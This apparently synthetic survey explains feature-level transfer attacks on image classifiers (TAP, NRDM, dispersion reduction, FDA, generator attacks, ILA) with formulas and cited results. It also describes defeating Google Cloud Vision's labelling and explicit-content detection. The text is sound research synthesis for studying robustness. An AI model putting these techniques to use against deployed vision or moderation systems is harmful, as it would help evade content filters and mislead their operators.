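# Adversarial attacks on hidden-layer features and how they transfer between image classifiers

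## Transfer attacks and the case for hidden layers

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change that makes a neural network misclassify it, although a person would still recognise the same object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that an image made to fool one network often fools another that was not used to make it. In one experiment, they split a set of handwritten digits in half, trained small networks on each half, and altered test digits until one network got every digit wrong. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of the altered digits, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of about the same size caused error rates of 2 to 3%. With larger alterations, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%,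 while noise still had almost no effect.

A transfer attack exploits this carry-over. The attacker holds one network, the surrogate model, and computes gradients on it to fool another network, the victim model. The attacker never sees the victim's weights or gradients. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adds a strict condition, shared by most work in this area, that the attacker sends the victim no queries while making the image. The attacker therefore gets no feedback on whether the image is getting closer to fooling the victim.

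The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16 in either direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept the budget at or below 16 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Experiments on feature-level attacks mostly use 8/255 or 16/255, and the higher budget is generous. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) cautions that the usual test, an untargeted attack from a ResNet-50 surrogate at 16/255, can overestimate genuine transfer, because changing only the surrogate can produce high scores on that test.

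An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim model assigns the image to any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model assigns it to a class the attacker chose beforehand. The success rate is the share of perturbed images for which the attack succeeds. Images that the victim would have misclassified anyway inflate the untargeted rate, so *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used only images that all the networks in the study classified correctly.

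In tests with 100 photographs and five networks, Liu and colleagues found that untargeted attacks transferred far more often than targeted ones. Untargeted images made on one network fooled each of the others between 61% and 95% of the time. When they made targeted images in a similar way, another network gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time. Both sets had an average pixel change of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, which is more than a budget of 16/255 would allow.

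### The baseline attacks

Most attacks change the image x to increase the classification loss J(x, y), which grows as the network's probability for the correct class y shrinks. The gradient of J with respect to x gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses only the sign of that gradient and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in a single step.

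Kurakin and colleagues turned this into an iterative attack, now usually called I-FGSM. It starts from the clean image x₀ = x and repeats a smaller step of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) )

Clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its clean value and within the range 0 to 255. A common setting is ten steps with α equal to a tenth of ε. A targeted attack uses the same procedure but takes steps that decrease the loss for the chosen class.

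*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced MI-FGSM, which replaces the current gradient with a decaying running sum of all the gradients so far, each scaled to the same size. This steadies the direction of the steps. Feature-level methods most often start from I-FGSM and MI-FGSM or are compared with them as baselines.

### Two families of classifier

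How well these attacks transfer depends heavily on the victim's architecture. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern occurs at each position, and the next layer runs its own filters over those maps. Early layers respond to local structure such as edges and textures, and later ones combine information from larger areas. VGG-16 is a plain stack of such layers. ResNet-50, the most common surrogate, also has shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output.

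A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Its layers then update each vector by attention, a weighted mixing that can draw on any patch in the image. Its hidden features are therefore lists of patch vectors rather than the filter maps of a convolutional network. ViT is the original design, and Swin is a later one that restricts attention to local windows.

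### Overfitting to the surrogate

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under one protocol, with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 16/255. Here is how the three baselines fared when ResNet-50 was the surrogate, in per cent of images misclassified:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
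|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time, but it fools VGG-16 in little more than a third of cases and the vision transformer in about one in thirteen. The simpler one-step attack fools the surrogate half as often as I-FGSM does, but it fools every victim model in the table more often.

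The standard explanation is that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate. According to Dong and colleagues, it greedily climbs to a poor local maximum of one network's loss, and that maximum depends on details that other networks lack. They say FGSM underfits instead, because it takes a single straight step and ignores how the loss bends. Their 2017 measurements mostly fit this explanation. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled Inception-v4 28.2% of the time, I-FGSM 22.8% and MI-FGSM 48.8%. But with Inception-v4 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, I-FGSM did slightly better than FGSM, by 35.8% to 32.7%.

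Some of FGSM's advantage may also come from the size of its perturbations. It moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, whereas ten small steps reach the limit only at pixels where the gradient never changes sign. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) points out that larger perturbations generally transfer better. A comparison at equal ε is therefore not quite a comparison at equal strength.

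*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence of overfitting. In its experiments, I-FGSM images made on one ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255 fooled a different ResNet-50 38.2% of the time, less often than they fooled VGG-19 (45.0%). The attack had evidently overfitted to the first model's particular weights, and the shared architecture did not prevent this.

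Li and colleagues also tracked the attack step by step on ten surrogate–victim pairs of VGG-19 networks. After the first few iterations, the surrogate's and victim's gradients at the same image pointed in increasingly different directions. This happens partly because the attack makes the surrogate's prediction wrong faster than the victim's. With the usual loss, the gradient at a network's output equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct label, written as a vector with a single 1, so the gradients diverge as the predictions do. Transfer improved markedly when the researchers replaced the surrogate's output gradient with the victim's. It also improved when they used the victim's pattern of active and inactive neurons in the later layers.

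### Splitting the network

Both of those substitutions concern the back part of the network, which suggests an attack that relies on it less. Feature-level attacks begin by cutting the surrogate in two:

f(x) = g(h(x))

The feature extractor h contains every layer up to and including a chosen hidden layer, and the classifier g contains the rest. h outputs the image's hidden features, and g turns them into logits, the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The split can come after any layer. In their ImageNet experiments on ResNet-50, Li and colleagues placed it after the second of the network's four main stages. For a clean image x and its perturbed version x′, the feature discrepancy is h(x′) − h(x).

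The budget limits how far x′ can lie from x in pixels, but only loosely limits the feature discrepancy. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, can magnify a change in its input. The bounds for the five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. Multiplied together, they allow a magnification of nearly 16,000 if normalisation layers are ignored, though real images may come nowhere near that.

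Measurements on actual images also show large growth. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) divided the size of the feature discrepancy by the size of the clean features at each layer of Inception-v3, averaging over 30 adversarial images. By the top layer, the adversarial changes had grown far beyond the effect of Gaussian noise. They also trained a filter to remove adversarial noise from the pixels. On images with a budget of 16, it cut the average distance from the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the network's accuracy stayed at about 14%. The remaining noise grew again through the layers, and at the top it was nearly as large as in the unfiltered images.

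*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this growth with a feature map from a middle layer of ResNet-50. For a clean photograph of a digital clock, the map responds mainly to the meaningful parts of the image. After an attack with a budget of 16, it responds across regions with nothing relevant in them, and the network classifies the image as "space heater". Xie and colleagues found this noise easy to see but hard to quantify across networks, because changes in architecture or training also change the scale of the features.

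Huang and colleagues observe that a larger perturbation in pixel space is also more visible. This link does not hold in a hidden layer, where some images within the same perturbation budget produce a much larger feature discrepancy than others. An attacker can search for those images without making the perturbation more visible.

A large discrepancy in the surrogate is useful only if it also appears in the victim. Feature-level attacks therefore rely on a premise from Li and colleagues, that different networks might have similar feature extractors h and differ more in the decision rule g that follows. "Similar" has to mean that the same change to the image disturbs both extractors, not that they match neuron by neuron, since two networks may order their channels differently or have different numbers of them. Li and colleagues' gradient analysis does not test this similarity, because they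 assume it and look only for differences in g.

The premise also fits poorly with the older account of transfer. Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the predicted class changes. These boundaries depend on the whole network, including g. Liu and colleagues plotted such boundaries on a plane through one photograph and found that the edges of the correct class lined up well across five networks. But farther from the photograph, the networks assigned different wrong labels, and even the three ResNets differed. For most images, the gradients of different networks were also almost at right angles. So networks could have similar boundaries around the correct class even though the quickest way out of it differed between them. Whether their hidden features are more similar has to be tested, so for now the premise is best read as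 a hypothesis.

### Three kinds of objective

Once the attacker has chosen a layer, they need a quantity to maximize or minimize there. The simplest choice is to maximize the distance ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖, regardless of direction. Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP) does this at all layers together, with an extra term that keeps the perturbation smooth.

Maximising distance alone does not ensure that the features move in a harmful direction, so a projection objective specifies a direction. The attacker fixes a vector v in feature space, called the directional guide, and maximises v · (h(x′) − h(x)), which measures the extent of the feature discrepancy along v. In the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) of Huang and colleagues, v is the feature discrepancy that a baseline attack such as I-FGSM has already produced. The new discrepancy can deviate somewhat from that direction and still increase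 the objective if it is large enough.

Weighted objectives instead treat features according to how much each contributes to the correct class. The attacker estimates an importance weight wᵢ for every hidden feature and minimises the sum of wᵢhᵢ(x′), which suppresses the features that support the correct class and strengthens those that count against it. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) averages gradients over randomly masked copies of the image to get its weights. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) adds up gradients along a path of images to calculate each neuron's share of the output. In both attacks, even a large change to a feature with a weight near zero has little effect on the objective.

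## Pushing hidden features away from their clean values

A feature-level attack that simply maximises the distance between h(x′) and h(x) needs no label. An earlier attack with a more specific aim had already revealed how far a faint change to the pixels can move hidden features. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source photograph and an unrelated guide photograph, then searched for a slightly altered source whose features matched the guide's:

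minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_guide)‖², with no pixel of x′ more than δ away from x_source

They set δ to 10/255. In one test, they drew 100 random pairs and matched features at a late layer of CaffeNet, an early convolutional network. The network never assigned an altered image to the source's class and assigned 95% of them to the guide's class, although the loss does not use class labels. In a similar test, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space in 71% of pairs.

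Networks that had played no part in making such images misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide's class. An attacker who wants any error, rather than a specific one, can therefore drop the guide and push the features away from their clean values.

### Distance at every layer

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, did this at many layers together. Their attack, TAP, maximises a sum of three terms:

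ℓ(x′, t) + λ · Σ_d ‖T(h_d(x′)) − T(h_d(x))‖ + η · Σ_i |R_i(x′ − x)|

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, with the surrogate's own prediction t in place of the true label, so TAP uses more than feature distance. The second term sums the distances between clean and perturbed features over the layers d. Before these distances are measured, T replaces each activation with the square root of its magnitude and keeps its sign, which stops a few large activations from dominating. In the third term, R_i is the average of the perturbation over a 3×3 patch of pixels. Its absolute value is large when neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, so this term favours smooth perturbations.

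Zhou and colleagues had two reasons for the distance term. First, in a deep network, the gradient of the classification loss becomes very small by the time it reaches the pixels, so a few steps achieve little. The gradient of a loss at an intermediate layer passes through fewer layers. Second, they expected a large change in the middle of the network to lead to a large change at the output. The smoothness term is based on the idea that convolutional filters blur away fine-grained noise layer by layer, while changes shared by neighbouring pixels survive.

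With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, TAP reduced Inception-v4's accuracy from 97.6% to 22.1%, compared with 47.3% for MI-FGSM and 70.2% for FGSM. TAP lost this advantage when VGG-16 was the surrogate, leaving Inception-v4 with 28.1% accuracy compared with 24.5% under I-FGSM. Zhou and colleagues note that gradients in VGG-16 are several orders of magnitude larger than in the more complex networks because it has relatively few layers. This fits their first reason for the distance term, since VGG-16 hardly has the problem the term was meant to fix.

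They also tested the two added terms separately. Adding only the distance term sharply lowered the accuracy of ordinary victims but barely affected adversarially trained ones, which had seen adversarial images during training as a defence. Adding only the smoothness term helped against all four adversarially trained victims but was slightly worse than I-FGSM on two of the ordinary ones. So the distance term accounts for TAP's transfer between ordinary networks, although some of TAP's lead may come from a larger perturbation. TAP's algorithm, as printed, finishes by pushing every altered pixel to the full budget, which I-FGSM does not do.

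### Distance at a single layer

*Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2018) removed the classification loss. Its neural representation distortion method (NRDM) maximises ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ at one middle layer of VGG-16, conv3.3. The first step has to be random noise or something similar, because the distance is zero at the clean image and its gradient there gives no direction to follow. The attack then takes up to 100 steps, clipping the image to the budget after each one.

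The idea came from a measurement on older attacks. As I-FGSM ran for more iterations on Inception-v3, the distance between clean and adversarial features shrank, and the attack transferred less well to Inception-v4. The distance did not shrink with MI-FGSM, which transfers better. This is only a correlation, but it suggested that maximising the distance directly might improve transfer.

The table shows the accuracy that victim models retained when Naseer and colleagues attacked them with images made using VGG-16, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. DIM is MI-FGSM with random transformations of the image at each step. The last column shows results for an Inception-ResNet-v2 adversarially trained on images made with an ensemble of networks.

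| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.3 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 96.9 |
| I-FGSM | 69.4 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 91.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 16.9 | 18.7 | 24.9 | 26.1 | 64.2 |
| DIM | 12.9 | 15.2 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 56.3 |
| NRDM | 5.1 | 6.2 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 75.3 |

NRDM is the strongest attack on the four ordinary victims but is weaker than MI-FGSM on the adversarially trained one. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to MI-FGSM and DIM using information about the decision boundary that NRDM doesn't have.

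NRDM's lead over the baselines is hard to interpret because the attacks used different step sizes. NRDM's steps are as large as the whole budget, while the baselines took ten steps of 1.6. Zhou and colleagues had run I-FGSM from VGG-16 on the same competition images, and it reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 24.2%, compared with 69.4% in the NRDM comparison. Their formula for I-FGSM uses full-budget steps, which is the most likely cause of the 45-point gap.

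The two papers also report different results for surrogates. Adding the distance term did not improve TAP on VGG-16 but improved it greatly on Inception-v3, whereas Naseer and colleagues found that Inception and ResNet surrogates did not allow enough distortion for their attack to work. TAP measures distance at many layers, takes five steps and keeps a classification loss, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

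A test of defences by Naseer and colleagues supports TAP's case for smoothness. They passed the images through total variation minimisation, a filter that removes fine-grained noise, before Inception-v3 classified them. At the stronger setting, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 24.0% under NRDM but only from 16.9% to 19.8% under MI-FGSM, so NRDM became the weaker attack. Much of the feature distance evidently came from fine noise that the filter could remove.

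Because the attack does not use a classification loss, it also works on systems that do not output ImageNet classes. Object detectors and segmentation networks, the latter of which label every pixel, often start from a network pre-trained for classification. NRDM images made on VGG-16 reduced the mean average precision (mAP) of RetinaNet, a detector, from 53.8% to 5.2%. mAP measures how accurately a detector identifies and locates objects. The pixel accuracy of SegNet, a segmentation network, fell from 79.7% to 32.6% on driving scenes. At 8/255, the drops were about 60% as large, with RetinaNet scoring 22.8% and SegNet 52.5%.

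### Flattening a feature map

An attack can also damage features without measuring their distance from the clean ones. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, started from the observation that people cannot make out objects in a photograph with very low contrast. Their attack lowers the contrast of a feature map rather than the image, by minimising the standard deviation of the map's values. According to an earlier version of the work, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), the ideal result is a map in which every element has the same value. Such a map gives later layers no information about what is where.

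Lu and colleagues also offer a short derivation. Suppose a single linear layer follows the features a, so that the logit of the correct class is w · a for some weights w. A small step that lowers the standard deviation moves every activation towards the average, and the logit then changes in proportion to

−Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

This is negative whenever activations with larger weights tend to be larger, as one would expect in an image that the network classifies correctly. However, a large w · a does not guarantee a positive covariance, because it can also come from a high average activation multiplied by a high average weight. The argument also shows only that the correct logit falls, not that it falls below the others, which may drop too. And the attack works on middle layers, with many non-linear layers between them and the logits. The derivation makes the method plausible, but the evidence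 that it works comes from the experiments.

Lu and colleagues made adversarial images on VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, then tested them on five detectors and two segmentation networks, using two datasets. Dispersion Reduction did the most damage in 25 of 30 detection tests and 11 of 12 segmentation tests. It lowered the detectors' average mAP to 12.8, compared with 16.7 for the best baseline. In segmentation, it lowered the average score for overlap with the correct regions to 20.0, compared with 25.9 for the best baseline.

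This comparison was fairer because the researchers ran the baselines both with their usual settings and with Dispersion Reduction's 100 steps of size 4. The latter settings made the baselines considerably stronger. Using VGG-16 to attack the detector YOLOv3, a plain iterative attack lowered mAP to 33.5 with its usual settings and to 21.6 with the longer run and larger steps. Dispersion Reduction lowered it to 19.8, and MI-FGSM did slightly better, lowering it to 19.0.

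Lu and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, taking its answers on clean images as correct. On 100 images per task, their attacks, crafted on VGG-16, reduced its labelling accuracy to 23% (41% for MI-FGSM), its detection of explicit content to 35% (62%) and the share of words it read correctly to 4.1% (15.9%). The gaps are wide, even though the samples were small and the baselines were returned to their default settings for this test.

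The Feature Disruptive Attack of Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, is more selective about which activations it lowers. At each position in a clean feature map, it computes the mean activation over all channels. It treats activations above that mean as support for the current prediction and those below it as the rest. It then raises the following quantity, summed over every non-linear layer of the network:

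log ‖activations that were below the mean‖ − log ‖activations that were above it‖

The Feature Disruptive Attack weakens strong responses and strengthens weak ones, so the features come to indicate things that are not in the picture. Ganeshan and colleagues wanted this effect because attacks on the class scores leave much of the original image recoverable from the hidden features, and tend to produce a wrong label that the network already ranked fairly high. On ResNet-152, with full access to the network and a budget of 4/255, an ordinary iterative attack changed 99.5% of labels, and the new label had ranked about 21st before the attack. The Feature Disruptive Attack changed 97.7% of labels, but the new label had ranked about 413th.

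They also attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioning network whose image-reading part was fine-tuned from Inception-v3. Using only the original Inception-v3 and a budget of 8/255, they reduced the network's score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, from 103.2 to 4.9. MI-FGSM reduced it to 49.2. Captions written for pure noise scored 2.8, so the attack left the network with almost none of the image's content. This is weaker evidence about transfer, though, because the image-reading part started from the surrogate's own weights.

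### Training a generator to make the perturbation

All these attacks optimise each image separately, with a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate at every step. A generative attack does most of this computation in advance. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to turn a clean image into a perturbed one, and clips its output to the perturbation budget. During training, the surrogate's weights stay fixed, and the generator's weights are updated using a loss computed from the surrogate's features. Afterwards, each new image needs only one forward pass through the generator and no gradients.

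Early generators learned from a loss on the surrogate's class scores. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (LTP; Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) replaced that loss with ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖² at one middle layer. The paper compared LTP with two score-based generators, GAP and CDA, using five convolutional networks in turn as the surrogate and a budget of 10/255. On networks other than the surrogate, the fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted label changes) averaged 86.8% for LTP, 76.5% for CDA and 73.5% for GAP.

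The generator's training images did not have to resemble the victim's. A generator trained on comics outperformed CDA by 90.8% to 80.5%, in averages that include the surrogate. With chest X-rays, the figures were 62.0% and 40.6%. All three methods levelled off at about 5,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. LTP also reduced the average mAP of four detectors from 62.7 to 9.3 with a budget of 16/255, compared with 14.4 for CDA. Against a ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training, LTP raised the error rate by only 3.3 points, while GAP and CDA each raised it by more than 5.

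In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the attacker knows nothing about the victim's task. They trained generators with one pass through ImageNet, then used them to attack classifiers of birds, cars, aircraft, house numbers and other images. The generator's loss is the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two feature vectors and not on their lengths, so scaling all the features up does not reduce the loss.

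Two optional additions address the change of domain. One rescales the training images with a random mean and spread to imitate other kinds of data. The other averages the surrogate's feature maps over all channels and gives more weight to the positions where the average is highest. This helps because a single channel may not respond to an unfamiliar object, but the average usually does. Zhang and colleagues report that their methods beat earlier attacks, including CDA and Dispersion Reduction, by up to 7.7% on average on broad categories and 25.9% on fine-grained ones such as car models.

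A generator cannot adapt much to the individual image. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) noticed that LTP and Beyond ImageNet Attack put nearly the same pattern on every image. To find out why, they measured how much LTP changed each of the 512 channels in the VGG-16 layer it attacks. LTP strongly disturbed one channel and moderately disturbed a handful of others, but about 424 (83%) hardly changed. The eight channels it changed most all responded to circular textures, and the generator drew circles. Although the loss was meant to disturb the whole layer, training had settled on one texture that produced a large distance from the clean features.

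To address this, they train a separate generator for each channel, which they call a neuron, using the distance in that channel alone. They trained all 512 briefly on about 3% of ImageNet, at 15 minutes each, for a total of 128 hours. They then ranked the generators by how well they fooled another network, DenseNet-121, and trained the best 40 in full. At a budget of 10/255, the top generator alone fooled 16 convolutional victims 84.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for LTP. Against seven transformers, its success rate was 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for Beyond ImageNet Attack.

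Nakka and Alahi also tried ten generators per image and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the rates to 93.9% and 44.9%. These rates are not comparable to ordinary transfer results, because the attacker has to query the victim to learn which of the ten images succeeded.

Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, examined the generator rather than the surrogate. The object's outline gradually blurs as an image passes through the generator's middle blocks. They separated each block's activations into foreground and background and measured how much the foreground overlapped with the true object. For Beyond ImageNet Attack, the overlap fell from 36.2% in the early blocks to 30.2% in the late ones. They suspected that the perturbation then spreads onto background regions that matter less to other networks.

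To prevent this, they keep a second copy of the generator, the teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the generator's. An extra loss penalises the generator when the features in its early blocks differ too much from the teacher's. The feature loss on the surrogate is unchanged, and making an image after training takes the same amount of computation. The overlap became steadier from block to block in five of the six generators they tested, but less steady in the sixth, LTP. They report better transfer across architectures, domains and tasks.

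Jeong and colleagues also criticise the fooling rate because it counts every changed label as a success, even when the victim misclassified the clean image and the attack happened to correct the mistake. They propose reporting these corrections separately.

### Distance without direction

A distance objective assigns the same value to harmful and harmless feature changes of equal size. For a small feature change Δ = h(x′) − h(x), the gap between the correct class's logit and a rival's changes by u · Δ, where u is the gap's gradient with respect to the features. Only the component of Δ along u affects this gap, but the distance ‖Δ‖ weights components in all directions equally.

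Suppose one perturbation produces a Δ of length 10, with 1 unit in the direction u that closes the gap, and another produces a Δ of length 5 lying entirely along u. The first scores twice as high on the objective but has a fifth of the effect. A large Δ can easily have little effect because conv3.3 in VGG-16 has about 800,000 activations, and almost any direction in a space with that many dimensions is nearly at right angles to u.

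Some of the attacks get a direction from another source. TAP gets one from its classification loss, which it keeps. The Feature Disruptive Attack chooses which way to push each activation by assuming that high activations support the prediction, an assumption Ganeshan and colleagues defend only as a usable approximation. ILA takes its direction from a baseline attack. Huang and colleagues do not expect that direction to be the best one for transfer, but they use it because it transfers far better than random noise.

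## Amplifying an existing perturbation at one hidden layer

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) uses an adversarial example from an earlier attack to set a direction in the feature space of one hidden layer. It then searches for an image that moves the features farther in that direction. Huang and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning an existing adversarial example, but the final form of the attack discards the example's pixels and keeps only their effect on that layer.

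The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a baseline attack such as I-FGSM on the surrogate to get a perturbed image x′.
2. Choose a hidden layer and record the feature discrepancy there, v = h(x′) − h(x). This is the directional guide, and it stays fixed from now on.
3. Return to the clean image by setting x″ = x.
4. Take repeated small steps that increase the dot product of the new discrepancy with the guide:

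x″ ← Clip( x″ + α · sign(∇[v · (h(x″) − h(x))]) )

Clipping works as in I-FGSM. ILA can start from the clean image without random noise, unlike NRDM, because v already supplies a direction there.

In the last step, the backward pass starts at the chosen layer with v in place of the usual loss gradient. The classifier g and the image's label affect the result only through the baseline attack that produced v. Each step also takes less compute than a step of I-FGSM, because it runs through only the layers up to the chosen one.

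Keeping v fixed may also help transfer, since I-FGSM's gradients drift away from the victim's as the attack goes on. Li and colleagues treat v as roughly proportional to the gradient of the loss at the clean features, where the surrogate's prediction is still correct. If so, ILA keeps reusing an early gradient that is still fairly well aligned with the victim's. The approximation requires the baseline attack to have moved the features roughly along that gradient, which several steps through a non-linear network may not do.

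### Two ways to balance size and direction

Suppose a layer has only two features and the guide is v = (2, 1). The attacker is choosing between two images, one with the discrepancy (4, 2) and the other with (5, −2). The second discrepancy is longer (5.39 versus 4.47), so an attacker maximizing distance alone would choose the second image. ILA maximizes the dot product with v, which is 2·4 + 1·2 = 10 for the first image and 2·5 − 1·2 = 8 for the second, so an attacker using ILA would choose the first.

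ILA allows a discrepancy to deviate from the guide's direction if it is large enough to compensate. A third image with the discrepancy (6, 0) would score 12, higher than both of the others, although its discrepancy points about 27 degrees away from v. Huang and colleagues intended ILA to give up some alignment for size in this way.

The dot product is the projection loss (with its sign reversed, since a loss is something to minimise). It equals the length of the guide, which is constant, times the length of the new discrepancy, times the cosine of the angle between them. Size and alignment therefore multiply, and a discrepancy at right angles to the guide scores zero however long it is. Huang and colleagues also define a flexible loss, which adds the two instead. With Δ for the new discrepancy h(x″) − h(x), the attacker maximises

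β · ‖Δ‖ / ‖v‖ + cos(Δ, v)

The weight β sets how much size counts relative to direction. In the two-feature example, (4, 2) is twice as long as the guide and has a cosine of 1, so it scores 2β + 1. The longer candidate, (5, −2), scores about 2.41β + 0.66. The flexible loss ranks (4, 2) higher when β is below about 0.8, as the projection loss does, and ranks (5, −2) higher when β is above that, as the distance objective does.

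This extra freedom gains little. In tests on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with a ResNet18 surrogate and the best settings for each loss, the flexible loss lowered the accuracy of three victims by 1.1 or 1.2 percentage points more than the projection loss did. The best β varied by model and took substantial tuning to find, while the projection loss worked without any. An attacker who cannot query the victim has no direct way to tune β, so the projection loss is the more practical choice.

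The flexible loss came first. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) used it alone, with β set to 3 or 5 depending on the baseline, and continued from x′ instead of returning to the clean image. This loss can't start from the clean image because the new discrepancy is zero there, which leaves the cosine undefined. With a ResNet18 surrogate and an I-FGSM guide, each victim's accuracy under the 2018 attack was within 0.3 points of its accuracy under the later one, so neither the restart nor the change of loss seems to matter much for transfer in that setting.

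### Results on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues gave every attack 20 steps. ILA used ten steps of a baseline to get its guide and ten more of its own. The budget was 0.015 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or slightly less than 4/255. The table shows each victim's accuracy, in per cent, under attacks made with ResNet18 as the surrogate. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. On clean images, all three victims scored about 95%.

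| Victim | I-FGSM | ILA from I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | ILA from MI-FGSM | TAP | ILA from TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 44.4 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8 | 27.7 | 35.1 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6 | 35.8 | 45.1 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 36.8 |

ILA improves on all three baselines, most of all on I-FGSM. It fools the surrogate itself slightly less often than I-FGSM does, leaving it with 7.6% accuracy rather than 3.3%. This would be expected if part of the I-FGSM perturbation exploits details specific to the surrogate.

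In the table, ILA with a direction taken from plain I-FGSM lowers every victim's accuracy more than TAP does, which maximises distance at many layers without a borrowed direction. The same holds for all twelve surrogate–victim pairs that Huang and colleagues tested with these four networks. They rebuilt TAP from its description because its code was not available, so their version may not match the original.

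A stronger baseline did not always make a better guide. MI-FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in all twelve pairs, but ILA did better with the I-FGSM guide in every pair. Huang and colleagues offer no explanation. One relevant difference is that a baseline's success depends on both the size and the direction of its perturbation, whereas ILA uses only the direction. Doubling the length of v would not change any step, because the update keeps only the sign of the gradient.

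DeepFool is a clearer example of this. It moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary and produces very small perturbations, which hardly transfer. SENet18 kept 87.4% accuracy on DeepFool images made on ResNet18. When ILA used the DeepFool perturbations as a guide, accuracy fell to 43.7%, about the same as with I-FGSM without ILA. Much of this gain must come from using the perturbation budget that DeepFool did not use, but the direction of DeepFool's perturbations was evidently useful too.

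Unused perturbation budget in I-FGSM is a less likely explanation for ILA's gain over it. ILA took steps of 0.006 and I-FGSM took steps of 0.002, so I-FGSM could have produced smaller perturbations. But larger steps did not help I-FGSM transfer. When Huang and colleagues raised its step size as far as 0.02, SENet18's accuracy stayed between 44.9% and 47.2% on a sample of 1,600 images.

All these ILA results use the third of ResNet18's four main stages. ILA beat I-FGSM at every layer the researchers tried, though the margin varied widely. In the 2018 paper, they also applied the attack to each of that stage's 256 channels separately and tested the images on GoogLeNet. Channels whose activations varied more across the dataset gave images that transferred better. Huang and colleagues take variance as a sign of how much information a channel carries, and infer that high-variance channels hold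 information that other networks share. These channels' activations may instead be easier to change by a large amount. The experiment used one surrogate and one victim and cannot separate the two explanations.

### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet photographs are larger and fall into 1,000 classes instead of ten. Huang and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the surrogate on 5,000 of these images, with a budget of 0.06, or about 15/255. TAP left Inception-v4 with 21.5% accuracy, and ILA lowered this to 16.3%. For Inception-ResNet-v2, the figures were 26.0% and 21.7%. ILA improved much more on DI²-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. It lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 26.7% on Inception-v4 and from 54.6% to 29.3% on Inception-ResNet-v2.

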